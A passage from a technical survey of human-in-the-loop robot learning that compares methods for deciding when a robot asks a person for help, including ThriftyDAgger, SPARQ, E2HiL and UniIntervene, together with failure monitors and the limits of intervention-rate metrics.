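| The robot asks when progress stalls | No request | A request after a second without progress | One useful request and a short delay |

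This example favours the progress rule. If the robot were about to knock the mug over, however, its progress would look normal until the damage was done, but the unfamiliar view might prompt it to ask for help in time. A progress rule also raises false alarms in tasks that require a pause or a backward step. It does resemble what people do, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to take over when progress stalls.

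### ThriftyDAgger: asking in unfamiliar or risky states

ThriftyDAgger learns by copying the person's corrections, as HG-DAgger does, but a program decides when to request them. The program uses two tests, and failing either one triggers a request.

The novelty test detects unfamiliar states by measuring how much the outputs of five versions of the policy vary. The program trains each version on a different random sample of the person's actions. Christiano and colleagues similarly used disagreement to choose clip pairs.

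The risk test detects states in which the robot is likely to fail, even if they are familiar. The program learns a value function Q(s, a) that estimates the discounted chance of completing the task, and defines the risk as 1 − Q(s, a). For example, when a robot is putting a ring over a peg, the ring may often get wedged against the side of the peg. This state is familiar, but the robot seldom succeeds from it.

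The supervisor sets the budget as a share of time steps, such as 1%. The program then sets each threshold so that 1% of the states visited so far exceed it. This fixes roughly how often the robot asks for help, however competent it is. A poor robot on a small budget asks only at its worst moments, and a good robot still asks at its least promising moments.

The robot gets control back only when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median. This stricter condition makes interventions longer but less frequent.

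Hoque and colleagues tested the method on the ring task in simulation. After training, the robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. Removing either test reduced ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49. In successful training attempts, ThriftyDAgger needed fewer interventions than HG-DAgger (0.88 against 1.49 per attempt) but more human actions (43.6 against 20.3). By the burden formula, it therefore burdens the person less only if each switch counts for more than about 38 steps. It also collected 4,153 corrective actions during training, compared with 1,705 for HG-DAgger, which may explain part of its higher success rate.

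The advantage of letting the robot ask is clearer when one person supervises several robots. In a user study, ten people each looked after three simulated robots doing the ring task. When no robot needed help, they played a card-matching memory game. They had no time for the game with HG-DAgger, because they had to watch all three robots. The study also included two older methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, which request help when they predict that the robot's action will differ from the person's.

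| Method | Interventions | Tasks completed by the robots | Pairs of cards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, robots completed 80% more tasks and participants found 58% more pairs than with the next best method. Participants steered for an average of 365 seconds with ThriftyDAgger and 533 seconds with HG-DAgger. But HG-DAgger required their attention for the whole 793-second session, so counting only steering time would miss about a third of the time it required.

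### SPARQ: asking when progress falters

SPARQ, the method tested in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (September 2025), tracks a measure of progress, such as the distance to the goal or the average return. It requests help if this measure gets clearly worse or has not improved for a set number of steps, provided that some of the budget remains and a minimum time has passed since the last request.

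The task was to pick up a cube with a simulated robot arm. The program was given the cube's position on the table and chose where to move the gripper. It received a reward for grasping the cube and smaller rewards for getting closer. An "oracle" supplied the feedback, and the study reports no human participants.

| When the robot asked | Success rate | Share of the feedback budget used |
|---|---|---|
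| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress faltered (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ used 13.4 percentage points less of the budget than constant asking, a relative saving of about 50%. Random asking saved slightly more. According to the study, this is because the task is simple and help is about equally useful at many moments. But SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random asking and spread its requests more evenly. Even constant asking used little more than a quarter of the budget, so the experiment did not test what happens when help runs out.

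Real supervisors also differ in how useful their help is. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, accounted for this by training an alert system on 134 simulated exploration runs to estimate both how well the robot would do alone and how much an intervention would achieve. The system mostly raises alerts when the robot is stuck and help is likely to work.

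Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, and they also checked the objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one with the learned alerts, one without alerts and one with fixed rules. The fixed rules raised an alert if the robot had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
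|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by a successful intervention | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

This is better evidence than SPARQ's for choosing carefully when to ask, because real people answered the alerts and the method was compared with a sensible rule instead of with asking at random. But most participants were novices, and the robot's own navigation did not learn from their help.

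### E2HiL: getting more from each correction

Another way to save human time is to learn more from the help a robot has already received. E2HiL, a method from January 2026, does this by changing which stored steps HIL-SERL and similar algorithms train on, based on how each step would affect the policy's entropy. The person still decides when to intervene.

Entropy measures how varied a policy's choices are. If a robot picks each of two grips half the time, the entropy is 0.69. The entropy is 0.33 if it picks one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always picks the same one. Entropy normally falls as a robot learns, but if it falls too early, the robot stops trying alternatives.

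E2HiL uses an action's probability and advantage to estimate how training on that step would change the policy's entropy. If an action is already likely and has a high advantage, training on it makes it even more likely, which lowers entropy. Training on a good but rare action raises entropy. The program ranks the steps in each batch by the size of this effect and discards the bottom 5% and the top 10%. Steps at the bottom teach the policy almost nothing, and those at the top could make it settle on one solution too soon.

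In one task, a robot had to touch a cube that could be in either of two places. Human corrections affected entropy about 50 times as much, on average, as the robot's own steps, and most of the steps that E2HiL discarded were corrections. With E2HiL, the robot learned to reach one place and kept exploring until it could reach the other too. With HIL-SERL, it learned more slowly and needed more help. Discarding the same number of steps at random did not produce the same benefit.

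E2HiL reports that success rose by 24.9% and interventions fell by 9.3% across ten real tasks. On six of these tasks, success rose from 66.7% to 84.2%, a gain of 17.5 percentage points or 26% in relative terms. The intervention rate on those six fell from 59.4% to 50.0%, which is 9.4 points or 16%, so the overall 9.3% is probably in percentage points as well. The overall 24.9% is harder to interpret, because the paper gives the gain on the other four tasks as a relative 45%. A person still controlled the robot for about half of its training on the six tasks.

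### UniIntervene: a program that does most of the rescuing

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, argue that most human help in robot training goes to robots that are in no danger but are getting nowhere. Their program detects such behaviour and tries to correct it before a person has to:

1. A value function, trained beforehand on successful and failed attempts, estimates how far the robot has progressed on a scale from 0 to 1.
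2. The program checks whether this value has risen by the expected 0.005 per step over the last eight steps.
3. If progress has stalled, the program searches a memory of earlier attempts for a similar situation and looks up a better state that the robot reached afterwards.
4. A separate recovery policy steers the robot towards that state. The recovery goes into the replay buffer, so the main policy can learn from it.

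The measure of stalled progress is

R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ (0.005 − ΔVᵢ),

where V is the current value, ΔVᵢ is the change in value i steps ago, and the sum covers the last eight steps. If the value has been stuck at 0.3, R is 0.7 × 5.7 × 0.005, or about 0.02. If it has fallen to 0.3 by 0.02 per step, R is about 0.10, and if it has risen to 0.3 by 0.01 per step, R is about −0.02. Using the trend avoids interrupting the robot every time the value dips, which often happens when it touches a surface or adjusts its grip.

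Deng and colleagues added this program to HIL-SERL and tested it on five tasks with a real robot arm, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. The success rate rose from 81% to 88%, and the intervention rate fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. With 20 test attempts per task, the rise in success amounts to seven more successes in 100 attempts and could be due to chance. The fall in interventions is more convincing because the rate fell by nearly half or more on every task.

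An alternative method, designed to recognise failures from camera images, reduced the intervention rate only to 24.6%, and the success rate fell to 77%. Failures are hard to recognise from images on some tasks. For example, a nearly inserted memory module looks much like a fully inserted one.

### UniIntervene++: learning when to hand back control

UniIntervene's value function and recovery policy stay fixed while the robot learns, so they may continue to interrupt a robot that has outgrown their help. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (October 2026), learns during training when to step in, what kind of help to give and when to hand back control. It chooses between three controllers:

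- the robot's current policy;
- a controller that steers the robot back to the path of a successful demonstration;
- a program that combines movements and gripper commands for the task, using the estimated positions of the objects.

The system learns the value of each choice from the task reward minus a small penalty for using either kind of assistance. If it always chose assistance, it could not detect when the robot had improved, so it sets aside periods in which the robot has to work without automated help. These periods get longer if the robot makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it.

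During training on a task that involved moving a ring, the policy's success rate rose from 0% to 88%, and its share of control rose from 36% to 91%.

The table compares UniIntervene with HIL-SERL, and UniIntervene++ with its best baseline on each measure. The two studies used different sets of tasks.

| System | Success rate | Change in success | Intervention rate | Change in intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
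| UniIntervene | 81% → 88% | +7 points (8.6% relative) | 34.3% → 14.6%, including only human control | −19.7 points (57% relative), compared with HIL-SERL |
| UniIntervene++ | 83.7% → 89.7% | +6 points (7.2% relative) | 14.3% → 0.8%, including only human control | −13.5 points (94.6% relative), compared with AutoSERL |

AutoSERL, the baseline for the last figure, guides the robot with one recorded demonstration. Relative reductions like these depend heavily on the baseline. When HIL-SERL learned to wipe a whiteboard, people controlled the robot for 30.5% of the steps in the June study and 63.1% in the October study, even though both studies came from the same research group and used the same model of robot arm.

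UniIntervene++ also replaces human help with automated help more than it reduces help overall. The robot received assistance for 56% of its training steps, nearly all of it automated. Without the task program, the robot never succeeded on either of the two tasks in this test. Much of the reduction in human control therefore depends on a program that already contains a good deal of knowledge about the task.

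### When the robot does not know that it needs help

A robot that decides when to ask for help has to judge its own competence, and it may be wrong. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, each request reduces the reward by 0.05, and help guarantees success. If the robot's true chance of succeeding alone is 50%, it should ask. But if it estimates that chance at 98%, it expects help to add only 0.02 to the reward, so it does not ask. A supervisor who has turned to other work may not notice the mistake.

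Checking whether several networks disagree can miss errors, because networks trained on similar data can all make the same mistake. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore uses separate detectors for erratic behaviour and for consistent behaviour that does not solve the task. For example, a robot that steadily pushes a jammed card is behaving consistently, so only a check on its progress would reveal the failure.

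Progress checks can fail too. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated value function may trigger recovery too early or too late. HIL-SERL can overestimate the value of states from which people have often rescued the robot. A progress check that relied on such estimates could miss trouble in the situations where people had helped most.

A less sensitive alarm gives fewer false alarms but misses more failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes an alarm that goes off only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its choice of action is uncertain. This alarm predicted 91% of failures. An alarm that needs only one of these signs catches more failures but interrupts more successful attempts.

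Results from simulation may also overstate how well monitors detect failures. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) measured how often a monitor gives a failed attempt a higher risk score than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Monitors scored 1.00 on one set of simulated tasks, but with a physical robot, a monitor scored 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another.

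Careful supervision was part of the reason, because the more failures people prevent, the fewer examples of failure a monitor has to learn from. In simulation, failed attempts ran until time was up, so about 65% of their frames showed the robot after it had begun to fail. On the physical robot, an operator stopped failing attempts early, so such frames made up only 9% to 14%.

### Fewer takeovers, but not always less watching

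Intervention rates count only the time a person spends controlling the robot. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that this time may fall while people spend more time on demonstrations, success labels, audits and maintaining the programs that check the robot. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, participants said that alerts reduced their need to monitor the robot, but they still had to follow its progress on a map throughout each session.

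Both versions of UniIntervene also keep a person available to take over in an emergency. In the longest training run for UniIntervene++, on the ring task, the robot was active for 131 minutes, and a person controlled it for 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. But takeovers in these experiments came mostly early in training, when the robot could enter unsafe states without warning, so someone had to be watching.
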